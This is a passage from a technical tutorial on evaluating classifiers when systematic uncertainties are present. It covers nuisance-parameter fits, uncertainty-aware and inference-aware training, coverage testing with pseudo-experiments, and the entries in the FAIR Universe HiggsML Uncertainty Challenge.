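After a fit, the evaluator should check the pull of each nuisance parameter, which is the distance the fit moved it divided by its original uncertainty. Suppose the classifier flags 130 of the 2,000 healthy people instead of 100. The estimated false positive rate is then 6.5% from the control sample, compared with 5.0% from the earlier studies, with an uncertainty of 0.5 percentage points. The fitted rate is 5.7%, a pull of +1.4, and the estimate of π falls from 1.0% to 0.2%.

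A pull of 1.4 sounds harmless, but it understates the conflict. The fitted value uses the earlier studies too, so the two cannot differ by much. In the Gaussian case, the expected spread of their difference is

√(σ₀² − σ̂²),

where σ₀ is the uncertainty before the fit and σ̂ is the uncertainty after it. Here this is √(0.50² − 0.37²) = 0.34 points, and the fit moved f by 0.68, or 2.0 times the expected spread. The evaluator should check whether the healthy group differs from the people in the earlier studies before combining them.

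A fit may show no pull even when the assumed false positive rate is wrong. Without a control sample, the fit has only one count, which it can match exactly by changing π. In the earlier example, where the false positive rate was really 6%, the fit would still return 5% with no pull. Detecting the error requires data that measure f separately from π.

The impact of a nuisance parameter is the change in the estimated parameter of interest when the evaluator fixes the nuisance parameter one fitted standard error away from its best-fit value and repeats the fit. For the flagged total without a control sample, the false positive rate has an impact of 0.58 points. If the true positive rate is uncertain by 0.03, its impact is 0.04 points. Ranking parameters by impact shows the authority where another measurement would help. Here, its money is better spent on testing healthy people, which constrains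 the false positive rate, than on measuring the true positive rate more precisely.

The evaluator should also compare each parameter's uncertainty before and after the fit. In the three-bin example, the fit reduces the reagent parameter's uncertainty from 1 to 0.25. The data can measure the shift this precisely because a shift of one unit changes the middle bin by 96 people, while chance changes it by only about 23.

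But the fit also assumes that the reagent moves every score by the same amount. It estimates the shift from the many people with scores near 1.64 and applies it to the few with scores above 3, where most of the information about π lies. If the reagent affects high readings differently, the tight constraint does not hold for them. The evaluator can test how much this assumption matters by giving the two score boundaries separate shifts, each with its original uncertainty of 1. The error on π then rises from 0.18 to 0.24 points. Unless repeated tests on the same blood samples show that the shift is uniform, 0.24 is the safer figure to report.

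### Learned densities in place of histograms

Histograms become impractical when each case has many features. Ten bins for each of six features would make a million bins, most of them empty. *Factorizable Normalizing Flows for parameter-dependent density morphing* (Valsecchi, Donegà and Wallny, 2026) replaces the histogram templates with a learned probability density that changes smoothly with the nuisance parameters.

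A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible map between complicated data and a simple distribution, which makes it possible to calculate the probability density of any case. Valsecchi and colleagues train one flow on nominal simulations and then freeze it. A second network learns how to carry a case y from shifted conditions back to the nominal ones. For a single feature, the correction is

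y₀ = y exp(s) + m,

and the density under condition ν is the nominal density at y₀ multiplied by exp(s), which accounts for stretching. Both s and m are quadratic functions of each nuisance parameter. For a reagent that raises every score by 0.1ν, s is zero and m is −0.1ν.

With several nuisance parameters, the method sums their contributions to s and m. Like templates, the network therefore needs only simulations with one parameter at a time set to +1 or −1. Optional cross-terms describe interactions between pairs of parameters, but training them requires extra simulations, and 100 parameters form 4,950 pairs.

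In a test with two nuisance parameters, the learned density lost a few thousandths of log-likelihood per case, relative to the known true density, when only one parameter was far from its nominal value. The loss exceeded 0.01 when both were. Adding cross-terms and simulations of the combined shifts kept it below 0.0033 everywhere.

These losses are small for each case but can add up over a dataset. A loss of 0.01 per case over 10,000 cases totals 100 units of log-likelihood, while the edge of a 95% interval lies 1.92 units below the maximum. Any part of the loss that is the same for every value of the parameter of interest cancels in the likelihood ratio. The remaining part can move the interval, and the average loss does not show how large that part is.

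A second paper, *Profiling Systematic Uncertainties in Simulation-Based Inference with Factorizable Normalizing Flows* (Valsecchi, Donegà and Wallny, 2026), uses these densities in a full fit. It measures a whole correction to a distribution, such as a detector calibration, instead of one number like π. Nobody can try every possible correction, so the method reverses the usual order and trains a network once to learn the best-fitting correction for each setting of the nuisance parameters. The systematic uncertainty is how much this correction varies across the settings that the data allow. The researchers estimate the statistical uncertainty by repeating the fit on randomly reweighted versions of the data. They tested the method on a synthetic dataset designed to resemble a particle-physics measurement.

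## Comparing classifiers by the final interval they give

An evaluator can also use a likelihood fit to choose between classifiers. Suppose the health authority can use either of two classifiers for its screening study. Classifier A is the familiar one, whose false positive rate of 0.05 is uncertain by 0.5 percentage points. Classifier B uses an extra blood marker. It has the same true positive rate and a false positive rate of 0.03, but the marker is sensitive to the reagent, so B's false positive rate in deployment is uncertain by 0.8 percentage points. The table assumes bell-shaped scores and 10,000 people, 1% of them sick.

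| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| Sampling error in the share of sick people, in points | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Error from the false positive rate, in points | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Total error, in points | 0.64 | 0.94 |

B has the higher AUC and the smaller sampling error, but its interval is almost 50% wider. If the authority screened fewer than about 550 people, sampling error would matter more and B would give the narrower interval. Which classifier is better therefore depends on the size of the study as well as on the scores.

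### When an uncertain feature is worth using

Nachman gives a rule for the simplest case, a count of the events that pass a selection. Suppose an existing selection leaves S signal events and B background events, with S much smaller than B and the expected background known exactly. The analyst considers a further cut on an independent feature. It would keep a share ε_S of the signal and a share ε_B of the background, and ε_B has an uncertainty δ. The cut improves the expected significance if

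ε_S S / √(ε_B B + (δB)²) > S / √B.

With r = δ/ε_B for the relative uncertainty, this becomes

ε_S / √ε_B > √(1 + r² ε_B B).

The left side is the gain from better separation, and the right side is the penalty for the uncertainty. Suppose the cut keeps half the signal and a tenth of a background of 10,000 events. The gain is 0.5/√0.1 = 1.58. The cut helps if r is 2%, which gives a penalty of 1.18, but hurts if r is 10%, which gives a penalty of 3.3. The two sides are equal when r is 3.9%.

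The penalty grows with the remaining background because a larger sample does not reduce the uncertainty in ε_B. The rule does not include AUC, which does not depend on δ.

A fit to several bins can tolerate more uncertainty than a single count, as the three-bin fit to the screening scores showed. An evaluator who plans to fit the scores should therefore compare classifiers using that fit, on the same Asimov dataset and with the same nuisance parameters.

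### Four ways to train the classifier

The developers can also account for the nuisance parameters during training. *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* (Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson, 2021) compares four strategies for doing this. Let g_ν(x) and h_ν(x) be the probability densities of signal and background cases under condition ν, with ν₀ the nominal condition. The table gives the score that a sufficiently flexible network would learn under each strategy from unlimited data with equal numbers of both classes.

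| Strategy | Training data | Ideal score for case x |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Condition ν₀ only | g(x) / (g(x) + h(x)), with both densities at ν₀ |
| Augmentation | Several conditions mixed together | The same ratio, with each density averaged over the conditions |
| Adversarial | Several conditions | A compromise between separating the classes and hiding ν |
| Parameterised | Several conditions, with ν as an extra input | g_ν(x) / (g_ν(x) + h_ν(x)) |

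Adversarial training uses a second network, the adversary, which predicts ν from the classifier's score. The classifier minimises

classification loss − λ × adversary's loss,

so it gains when the adversary predicts badly. A larger λ pushes it harder towards invariance, meaning a score whose distribution does not change with ν.

Because a classifier trained by augmentation does not receive ν, it learns one average response to all the conditions, which may not be the best for any of them. A parameterised classifier takes ν as an input, so it is in effect a family of classifiers, with the best one for each condition.

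If the condition is recorded for every case, it can be given to the classifier as an ordinary feature, and no special method is needed. For example, a hospital can include which reagent it used for each sample, even though the reagent is unrelated to who is sick. In a simulated search, Nachman gave a classifier the measurement resolution of each event. The final interval became narrower, although resolution had the same distribution in signal and background.

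### A two-dimensional example

Ghosh and colleagues first test the strategies on simulated cases with two features. The nuisance parameter ν is an angle with a nominal value of 45°. Signal cases follow a round bell curve centred at (cos ν, sin ν), and background cases follow one centred at (−cos ν, −sin ν). Both have a standard deviation of 0.7. Changing ν rotates the two centres around the origin but keeps them 2 units apart.

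For these densities, the ideal parameterised score is

1 / (1 + exp(−2(x₁ cos ν + x₂ sin ν)/0.49)),

which depends only on a case's position along the line through the two centres. The nominal classifier always uses the 45° line. When the true angle is ν, the centres are only 2 cos(ν − 45°) apart along that line, so its AUC is

Φ( √2 cos(ν − 45°) / 0.7 ).

This gives an AUC of 0.978 at 45° and 0.923 at 90°. Ghosh and colleagues measured 0.978 and 0.924 on simulated data. The parameterised classifier keeps an AUC of 0.978 at both angles if it receives the right value of ν. However, small errors in ν reduce the nominal classifier's AUC very little, and at 55° it would still be 0.977.

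Augmentation does not help at 90°. Ghosh and colleagues trained on 21 angles spread evenly from 0° to 90°, which again average 45°.

A score whose distribution within each class is exactly invariant to the angle ν cannot separate signal from background here. The background at ν lies where the signal would lie at ν + 180°, so if each class has the same score distribution at every angle, the two classes also have the same distribution as each other. This holds even if the angles are limited to a quarter of the circle, because for these bell curves a score distribution that is exactly constant over part of the circle is constant over all of it. Ghosh and colleagues therefore looked for a compromise, but found no setting of the adversarial classifier that performed well at both 45° and 90°.

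### Profiling instead of knowing the condition

The true ν is unknown in deployment, so the analyst profiles it in the fit for the signal strength μ. The new step is to rerun the classifier on the observed and simulated cases for each trial value of ν, with that ν as an input, and bin the new scores.

The observed histogram changes during the fit because the classifier does. The factorials in the Poisson probabilities therefore no longer cancel, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that the analyst must include them. The fit also compares the probabilities of different histograms, which is not quite the same as a likelihood for one fixed set of counts. This should matter little in the angle example, since the expected histogram has the same shape at every ν. It could distort the interval in other problems, so the analyst should check coverage on simulated data.

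With data generated at 45°, the nominal and parameterised classifiers measured μ equally well, and the other two were somewhat worse. At 90°, the intervals became much wider for every classifier except the parameterised one. The nominal classifier also could not distinguish 90° from 0°, because both are 45° from its nominal angle, whereas the parameterised classifier excluded the small angles. The ranking was the same when a separate simulated measurement of ν replaced the constraint term.

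### The tau-energy test

The second test uses simulated decays of Higgs bosons to tau particles, taken from a 2014 machine-learning competition. Each event has 29 features, and the nuisance parameter is the tau energy scale, with a nominal value of 1. Lowering it to 0.9 leaves 14% fewer events above the minimum energy, and raising it to 1.1 leaves 14% more. Ghosh and colleagues trained the parameterised, augmented and adversarial classifiers on 24 values of the energy scale between 0.7 and 1.4, then fitted μ in data generated at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1.

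At 1.0, the nominal and parameterised classifiers were again the best. At 0.8 and 1.1, the parameterised classifier matched networks trained specifically for those values, while the nominal classifier gave wider intervals. The results are presented as likelihood curves, without numerical interval widths.

These are large shifts. In the later Higgs dataset of Benato and colleagues, the tau energy scale has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a value of 1.1 would be ten standard deviations from nominal, and 0.8 is outside the permitted range. The advantage over nominal training would probably be much smaller for a typical shift in that dataset. Ghosh and colleagues also used the same simulated events for the templates and the "observed" data, because they had too few to split. They compared interval widths but did not test coverage.

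Parameterised training needs examples at enough values of ν for the network to interpolate between them. In a simpler example, Nachman trained at five values of the measurement resolution, and the network also worked at two values in between. He expects the approach to suit parameters such as an energy scale, which an analyst can change by recalculating the features of existing events. The approach is harder to use when every new value requires another full detector simulation, or when many parameters must be varied together.

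A reagent that raised all the screening classifier's scores by the same amount would leave people in the same order, so a parameterised version would rank them no better. The parameterised version could help if the reagent made one blood marker less informative, because it could then rely more on the others.

### Training on the final uncertainty

A parameterised classifier still learns to separate the two classes. Inference-aware training instead minimises the uncertainty that the final fit would report. INFERNO, a method published by De Castro and Dorigo in 2019, is an early example. At each step of training, the computer fills the score histograms, builds the likelihood, and calculates its Fisher information, a matrix F that measures how sharply the likelihood peaks in each parameter. With one nuisance parameter ν, the expected variance of the estimate of μ is

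1 / (F_μμ − F_μν²/F_νν).

The subtracted term is the information lost because a change in ν can look like a change in μ. For a single bin, the uncertainty in μ is √(n + d²)/s, where s is the number of signal cases, n is the total number of cases, and d is the change in the count when ν changes by one standard deviation.

Suppose one network gives a bin with s = 90, n = 900 and d = 60, and another gives s = 80, n = 1,000 and d = 20. Without the nuisance parameter, the uncertainties are 0.33 and 0.40, so the first network looks better. Including the parameter raises them to 0.75 and 0.47, so training on the final uncertainty would favour the second network.

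A small change in the network usually moves no case across a histogram's bin edges, so the counts stay the same and provide no gradient to guide training. INFERNO replaces the bins with a smooth approximation. In *Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings for binned-likelihood analyses*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) kept the bins when calculating the loss, but substituted a simple linear function within each bin when updating the network. This function can push cases towards a neighbouring bin.

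CMS, a general-purpose experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, applied the method to Higgs bosons decaying to tau particles. The researchers first gave the network 300 steps of ordinary training, because training only on the final uncertainty tends to collapse the scores into a few bins. The table compares the expected uncertainty on the signal strength after ordinary training and after training on the final uncertainty.

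| Measurement | Ordinary training | Training on the final uncertainty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Higgs bosons, two-class network | +0.62 / −0.60 | +0.47 / −0.44 | 25% |
| All Higgs bosons, seven-class network | +0.49 / −0.47 | +0.42 / −0.40 | 15% |
| Higgs bosons from gluon fusion | +0.81 / −0.77 | +0.71 / −0.68 | 12% |
| Higgs bosons from vector boson fusion | +0.85 / −0.81 | +0.73 / −0.67 | 16% |

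In the two-class case, the statistical part rose from 0.29 to about 0.31, while the systematic part fell from about 0.54 to 0.34. The network had learned to rely less on a mass estimate that made the result sensitive to the simulation of Z bosons, and the impact of the nuisance parameter for that simulation fell by nearly 60%.

Only some of the gains come from handling systematic uncertainty better. For vector boson fusion, most of the uncertainty was statistical, and the improvement was in that part. Ordinary training is designed to separate all seven classes, including backgrounds whose separation does little to improve the measurement. Even with ordinary training, using seven classes instead of two reduced the uncertainty on all Higgs bosons by about a fifth. An evaluator should therefore compare inference-aware training with a strong conventional classifier.

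The figures are expected results from an Asimov dataset, and the fit included 86 of the 224 nuisance parameters in the corresponding analysis. It omitted the uncertainty from the small number of simulated events in each bin, as well as most parameters that change only the total number of events. Omitting those parameters makes little difference to training, because rearranging the scores cannot reduce an uncertainty that changes every bin by the same percentage.

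Training on the uncertainty also makes the result depend more on the list of nuisance parameters. The CMS Collaboration describes a situation where a model disagrees with the data, but a variation included for a different reason happens to cover the disagreement. A network trained this way may select cases for which that variation is small. The disagreement could remain, and the interval would then be too narrow to include it. Random errors in a simulated variation can also mislead the training.

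After this training, a high score does not necessarily mean that a case is likely to be signal. The likelihood does not depend on the order of the bins, so the network can put useful signal cases in any of them. An evaluator therefore can't interpret the score as a probability or use AUC to rank the network, since AUC depends on the order of the scores and the network wasn't trained to order them.

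### Using a density ratio for every event

ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment, went further by using neural simulation-based inference, which replaced the histogram in its most sensitive region with a probability density ratio for each event. *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) applied the method to Higgs bosons produced far above their usual mass and decaying to four leptons, here electrons or muons.

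In an ordinary mixture of signal and background, one ideal score is enough for every signal strength, because changing μ changes only the proportions. But the four leptons can also appear without a Higgs boson, and in quantum theory the two possibilities interfere. For one production process, the expected density of events is proportional to

μ n_S p_S(x) + √μ n_I p_I(x) + n_B p_B(x),

where the terms represent signal, interference and background, and each n is the expected number of events at μ = 1. The interference is negative overall, so its n_I is too. The best score for distinguishing μ = 0.5 from 1 may therefore differ from the best score for distinguishing 1 from 2.

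The ATLAS researchers trained networks to distinguish simulated events of each kind from a fixed reference sample, averaging 100 to 700 networks per kind. An ideal score s gives a density ratio of s/(1 − s), just as a domain classifier gives importance weights. The researchers combined these ratios using the formula for the chosen μ. The reference density cancels when the analyst compares two signal strengths. To check the ratios, the researchers used them to reweight simulated events. Another network could not distinguish the reweighted sample from one simulated directly at the target signal strength.

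The expected significance rose from 0.5 standard deviations in the previous analysis to 1.3 in the new one, which used the same collisions and event selection. The observed significance was 2.5, but the expected value is the fairer measure of the method because it does not depend on fluctuations in the real data. The comparison is between two complete analyses, so it does not measure the effect of the density ratios alone.

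Simpler problems may not need this method. In Nachman's simulated search, which had no interference, two well-chosen bins captured nearly all the information, and twenty bins gave the same power as an unbinned analysis.

### Internal measures of robustness

Calculating the final interval for every candidate takes work, so developers may prefer to inspect the network's representation, the internal numbers from which it makes its prediction. *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias* (Pan, 2026) tested one such shortcut. The network divided its representation into one channel for the class and another for detector conditions. After training, a separate network was used to predict the class from the conditions channel. More accurate predictions meant that more class information had leaked into that channel.

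Pan compared leakage with the bias in a fitted signal strength, using simulated jets from top quarks. The fit included uncertainty in the energy scale but not the other detector shifts in the test data. Across 18 trained models, the rank correlation between leakage and the largest bias was only 0.036.

Pan then fixed the procedure before repeating the comparison on new data with three random starts. Dividing the representation greatly reduced leakage each time and changed the classifier's AUC by at most 0.0011.

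| Random start | Change in leakage AUC | Largest bias, shared representation | Largest bias, divided representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | −0.336 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| 42 | −0.319 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 43 | −0.318 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

Bias increased in two of the three runs, so a developer cannot assume that a cleaner representation will give a less biased measurement. Pan's suggested explanation is that the leakage measure averages over the whole channel, while a small error in a few signal-rich bins can dominate the fitted result. Three runs on one dataset cannot show that reducing leakage generally makes bias worse, and Pan limits the conclusion to this procedure.

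### When invariance is the better choice

Invariance can still help when the analysis is a simple count and the uncertainty is large enough to fail Nachman's rule. It also gives the analyst one fewer strong dependence to model. The evaluator should keep the original uncertainty in the list of uncertainties, because a classifier that is insensitive to one simulated variation can remain sensitive to the real effect behind it.

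Some methods of estimating background require independent features. In the ABCD method, physicists divide events by whether they pass each of two cuts, one on each of two features. Suppose 200 background events pass only the first cut, 300 pass only the second, and 6,000 pass neither. If the two features are independent in the background, about 200 × 300/6,000 = 10 background events should pass both. If one feature is a classifier score that depends on the other, the true number could be 15, and the analyst would mistake the extra five events for signal. Training the score to be independent of the other feature prevents this.

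Physicists also search for a new particle by looking for a narrow peak in a mass distribution, and they estimate the background under the peak from the events on either side. A classifier that has learned the expected mass may select background events near that mass and create a false peak. Here too, making the score independent of mass can be worth some loss of separation between signal and background.

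A clinic that must classify one patient at a time may also prefer an invariant or augmented classifier. A parameterised classifier needs a value of ν to give a score, and the clinic can learn almost nothing about the reagent's effect from a single patient's results. The health authority can estimate that effect from thousands of scores or from a control sample, so it could use a parameterised classifier for its study even if the clinic could not use one for diagnosis.

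## Testing intervals on simulated data and the Higgs uncertainty challenge

Whichever classifier the health authority chooses, its final interval is useful only if such intervals contain the true value as often as stated. The evaluator can't check this with a single real study, because nobody knows the true share of sick people and the study gives only one interval. The evaluator can instead run the analysis on pseudo-experiments, which are simulated datasets with known true values.

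1. Choose a true value for the parameter of interest and draw the true conditions, such as the false positive rate.
2. Simulate a dataset under those conditions, including any control sample.
3. Run the whole analysis on it, without using the true values.
4. Record the interval's width and whether the interval contains the true value.
5. Repeat many times, then report the coverage and the mean width.

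A coverage c estimated from N independent pseudo-experiments has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/N). For an interval meant to cover the true value 68% of the time, this is 4.7 percentage points with 100 pseudo-experiments, 1.5 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. The evaluator needs both coverage and width, because an interval from 0% to 100% for the fraction who are sick would always contain the true value.

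The third step should include everything the analyst would do with real data, such as choosing the bins or restarting a fit that fails. The simulated cases should be separate from those used to train the classifier and build the templates. Otherwise, the test data would contain the same random errors as the templates, and the test would miss them.

### Coverage at fixed conditions and on average

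Measured coverage also depends on what varied between pseudo-experiments. In the screening study without a control sample, most of the total error of 0.64 points came from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which earlier studies estimated at 5%, give or take 0.5 points. The table gives approximate coverage for an interval of plus or minus one standard error when 1% of people are sick.

| True false positive rate | Earlier estimate always 5% | Earlier studies simulated afresh |
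|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 98% | 68% |
| 5.5% | 59% | 68% |
| 6.0% | 4% | 68% |
| Drawn from a bell curve (mean 5%, standard deviation 0.5 points) | 68% | 68% |

In the middle column, the analysis always assumes a rate of 5%, give or take 0.5 points. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate varies by only 0.28 points, so an interval of ±0.64 points nearly always contains the truth. If the true rate is 6%, the estimates centre on 2.2% sick instead of 1%, and the interval rarely extends down to 1%. Coverage averages 68% only because the simulation draws the true rate from the same bell curve that the analysis assumes.

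In the last column, each pseudo-experiment also simulates the earlier studies, so their estimate varies around the true rate. This gives coverage in the strict sense defined at the start, which must hold at every true value. It is the better test when the constraint comes from a real measurement. If the constraint is only an expert's opinion, there is no measurement to simulate, and the evaluator should report coverage at several fixed values as well as the average.

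### The Higgs challenge

The most complete public test of this kind is the FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge, a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It used the Higgs dataset described earlier, which has 280 million simulated collisions and six distortions. Participants had to write a program that took one unlabelled dataset and returned a 68.27% confidence interval for the signal strength μ, whose true value was between 0.1 and 3.

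The organisers tested each program in trials of 100 pseudo-experiments. All 100 had the same signal strength μ, but each had its own distortions, as Bhimji, Calafiura and colleagues explain in their slides *HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge*. The coverage in a trial is therefore an average over the nuisance parameters at a fixed μ. A program with 68% coverage might have more or less than that at a particular tau energy scale. The difference is probably small for the tau and jet energy scales, which a fit can measure well from the data, and larger for the total background, which a fit can't measure as well.

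### The score

If w is the mean width of the intervals and c their coverage, the score is

−ln((w + 0.01) f(c)),

where higher is better. The 0.01 limits the reward for unrealistically narrow intervals. The penalty f(c) is 1 when c is within two standard errors of 0.6827. With σ = √(0.6827 × 0.3173/N), it is otherwise

- 1 + ((0.6827 − 2σ − c)/σ)⁴ if coverage is too low,
- 1 + ((c − 0.6827 − 2σ)/σ)³ if coverage is too high.

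For 100 pseudo-experiments σ is 0.0465. An entry with a mean width of 0.50 would get these scores.

| Coverage | Penalty f(c) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.590 to 0.776 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.500 | 14.7 | −2.0 |
| 0.865 | 8.0 | −1.4 |

The coverages of 0.500 and 0.865 are equally far from the target, but the lower one receives a larger penalty. Benato, Bhimji and colleagues chose this asymmetry because particle physicists would rather overstate an uncertainty than understate it. Between two and three standard errors from the target, just outside the permitted band, low coverage instead receives a slightly smaller penalty than high coverage, because the fourth power of a number below 1 is smaller than its third power.

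### An unbinned fit

Two entries shared first place. One came from a team at the Institute of High Energy Physics (HEPHY) in Vienna, and Benato, Giordano and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Unbinned inclusive cross-section measurements with machine-learned systematic uncertainties*. Like the ATLAS measurement in the previous section, this entry estimates a density ratio for every event.

1. Divide the events into regions. The most useful one has about 226 expected Higgs events and 57,000 background events. The fit uses the features of individual events in three regions and only the total counts in three others, which help to measure the backgrounds.
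2. In each of the three detailed regions, train a classifier on undistorted simulations to recognise the Higgs signal and the three backgrounds. After a correction for how common each process is, its output g gives the expected share of each process among events with features x.
3. Calibrate these shares with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases from the classifier's raw output to the observed frequency.
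4. Train further networks to tell distorted events from undistorted ones. For each process, they give a factor S, the density of events at x under the distortion divided by the density without it.
5. Combine the outputs into a likelihood, profile the six nuisance parameters and read off the interval for μ.

The factor S covers the three distortions that change an event's features. For one of them, with a shift of ν standard deviations, it has the form

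S = exp(ν Δ₁(x) + ν² Δ₂(x)),

where a network learns Δ₁ and Δ₂. With all three distortions, there are also terms for each pair. The other three nuisance parameters change only the amount of background, so the fit can include them exactly. The density at x, relative to its value for μ = 1 and no distortion, is

R(x) = μ g_H S_H + 1.001ᵃ (g_Z S_Z + 1.02ᵇ g_t S_t + 1.25ᵈ g_V S_V),

where H, Z, t and V stand for Higgs, Z boson, top-quark and diboson events, and a, b and d are the shifts of the three background parameters in standard deviations.

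The log-likelihood adds ln R(x) over the observed events and subtracts the change in the expected total. Suppose 2% of undistorted events at some x are Higgs events. Raising μ from 1 to 2 gives R = 1.02, so each event observed there slightly raises the log-likelihood. The same change adds 226 expected events to the main region, which lowers the log-likelihood unless enough observed events look like signal.

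Without the calibration in step 3, the estimate of μ was wrong by 0.3 to 0.4, about twice the final error. The calibration changed the estimated share of Z boson events by at most 2%, but the main region contains about 41,000 of these events, and 1% of that is nearly twice the Higgs signal.

### The gain over a binned fit

Benato, Giordano and colleagues built a binned version of the same analysis to measure the benefit of using individual events. They sorted events by the classifier's signal output and, starting from the most signal-like, closed each bin when S/√(S + B) reached 2 or stopped rising, where S and B are the expected signal and background counts. Both versions used the same control regions and constraint terms. On an Asimov dataset with μ = 1, the error on μ was ±0.21 with the binned fit and about 20% smaller, ±0.17, with the unbinned fit. The expected significance of the signal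 rose from 3.6 standard deviations with the binned fit to 4.8 with the unbinned fit.

Much of this gain seems to come from measuring the distortions better. The impact of the jet energy scale on μ fell from 11.5% to 4%, which accounts for about three quarters of the reduction in variance if the uncertainties add in quadrature. The binned fit sorts events by one number, so it may group together events that respond differently to a change in jet energy. The unbinned fit can use that difference.

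The binned fits in this comparison used only the signal output, so the result doesn't show that every binned fit would be 20% worse. Finer bins gave similar results, but a binned fit that also used another output, chosen for its sensitivity to jet energy, might recover some of the difference.

### Contrastive flows and a calibrated band

The other winning entry did use bins. Ibrahim Elsharkawy, a physicist at the University of Illinois, competed as IBRAHIME, and Elsharkawy and Kahn (2025) present the method in *Contrastive Normalizing Flows for Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Estimation*. A contrastive flow for the signal is a normalizing flow fitted to signal events, with a penalty for giving high density to background events. With unlimited data it would learn

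p(x) ∝ max(p_s(x) − c p_b(x), 0),

where p_s and p_b are the signal and background densities and c sets the strength of the contrast. At a point where p_s is 0.3 and p_b is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.2 for c = 0.5, but for c = 2 it is negative and the learned density is zero. A larger c keeps only the regions most typical of signal.

1. Keep events with one or two jets, and treat the two groups separately. Events without jets made the results worse.
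2. For each group, train four flows on undistorted events, two for the signal and two for the background, with c set to 0.5 and 2.
3. Give the four resulting scores and the original features to a classifier, and train it on 1,000 distorted datasets.
4. Put the classifier's scores for a new dataset into a histogram, then use templates to fit μ and the tau and jet energy scales together.
5. Convert the estimate of μ into an interval with a Neyman construction.

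With six nuisance parameters, 1,000 settings allow only about three values of each. Elsharkawy and Kahn argue that this is enough because the flow scores change little under distortion. In their example with two bell-shaped classes, rotating the data can move a background point across an ordinary classifier's boundary, but the signal flow's density at the point's new position is still close to zero.

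The Neyman construction uses pseudo-experiments to build the interval instead of only testing it. For each possible true μ, the analyst simulates many datasets and records the range that contains the middle 68% of the estimates. The interval for a real estimate consists of every μ whose range includes that estimate. If the range for μ = 1 is 0.75 to 1.25, an estimate of 1.2 keeps 1 in the interval, but an estimate of 1.3 excludes it. This gives the right coverage even if the fit is biased, provided the simulations are realistic. If the simulations also draw the distortions at random, the coverage is correct only on average over those distortions.

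### The third entry

Yota Hashizume of Kyoto University, competing as HZUME, estimated intervals for μ using four models and no explicit likelihood. One decision-tree model estimated the probability that each event was signal, and the program summarised these probabilities for the whole dataset by their mean, variance and quantiles. Another model predicted the distortions from the average features. A third model used these summaries to choose among five equal ranges of μ, and a fourth used them to predict the ends of the interval directly. The program used the third model when μ seemed close to 0.1 or 3 and the fourth elsewhere.

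Training took one hour on a single processor core, compared with 200 core hours for HEPHY and 10 hours on a graphics processor for IBRAHIME. But a model that predicts μ from a dataset learns which values of μ were common in training, so its intervals can have the right coverage on average over those values but poor coverage at some of them.

### Why the scores became negative

The public leaderboard used ten trials, with different pseudo-experiments for each submission. For the final ranking, the organisers ran the three best entries on the same 1,000 trials, drawn from private data. The coverage and width in the table come from the winners' page, FAIR Universe's *Higgs Uncertainty Challenge*. The last column gives the score each entry would get from its average width with no penalty.

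| Entry | Public score | Final score | Average coverage | Average width | Score without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEPHY | 0.878 | −0.582 | 66.8% | 0.460 | 0.76 |
| IBRAHIME | 0.823 | −0.576 | 67.0% | 0.497 | 0.68 |
| HZUME | 0.179 | −2.165 | 66.6% | 0.813 | 0.19 |

The minus signs appear both on the winners' page and in the paper by Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, so they are not a misprint. Wider intervals explain only about 0.12 of HEPHY's fall of 1.46. The rest must come from the coverage penalty, although HEPHY's average coverage of 66.8% is well inside the permitted band for 100 pseudo-experiments.

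Averaging coverage over trials can hide poor coverage in individual trials. Suppose an entry with a width of 0.50 has a coverage of 0.500 in half its trials and 0.865 in the other half. Its average coverage is 0.683, almost exactly on target, but its average score is −1.7. *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) plots the results of individual trials, with scores from about 1 down to −6. If every trial had a true coverage of 68.27% and the band for 100 pseudo-experiments applied, chance alone would lower the average score by less than 0.01. Either coverage varied considerably with μ, or the final calculation used a larger N and therefore a narrower band.

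The public scores were probably also too favourable. Participants could submit repeatedly, and only the best submission went forward, so a lucky set of ten trials helped. The same bias arises when a developer tries many analyses on a small test set and reports the best one.

HEPHY led on the public leaderboard, but IBRAHIME finished 0.006 ahead in the re-evaluation. The organisers repeatedly resampled the results (a bootstrap) to see how much the scores vary by chance. They could not reliably rank the two entries, so they declared a tie. HEPHY's intervals were about 8% narrower on average, while IBRAHIME had a slightly smaller coverage penalty.

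Benato, Bhimji and colleagues note that the two winners' results were not very correlated, which implies that a better method is still possible. For example, the average of two unbiased estimates with equal errors and a correlation of 0.5 has a 13% smaller error than either one.

All three average coverages were 1.3 to 1.7 points too low. If the 100,000 pseudo-experiments had been independent, the standard error would be only 0.15 points. They were not fully independent, because the organisers drew them from a private pool that Chakkappai and colleagues describe as equivalent to 60 datasets. Every pseudo-experiment therefore shares the pool's sampling error, which is 1/√60, or 13%, of the error in one dataset. An offset of that size would lower coverage by about 0.4 points, which is too little to explain the shortfall.

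Making the intervals about 3% wider would correct the average coverage, but the score gave participants little reason to do so. This is because, with 100 pseudo-experiments per trial, narrowing correct intervals by 3% raises the score by about 0.03 and lowers coverage to 66.8%, which is usually still within the permitted band.

### Intervals cut off at 3

Participants knew that μ would never exceed 3, so their programs could cut off any interval there. Shortening an interval of 2.6 to 3.2 to 2.6 to 3.0 makes it a third narrower and cannot remove the true value. The leading entries' intervals were therefore narrower on average at high values of μ. Benato, Bhimji and colleagues write that this was the only competition-specific trick they could identify, and that it would be meaningless in a real measurement, where nobody knows the maximum.

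An evaluator can avoid the problem by simulating true values both inside and outside the range of interest, but comparing interval widths only inside it. However, an interval can properly stop at a natural limit, such as zero for the share of sick people.

### Later work on the dataset

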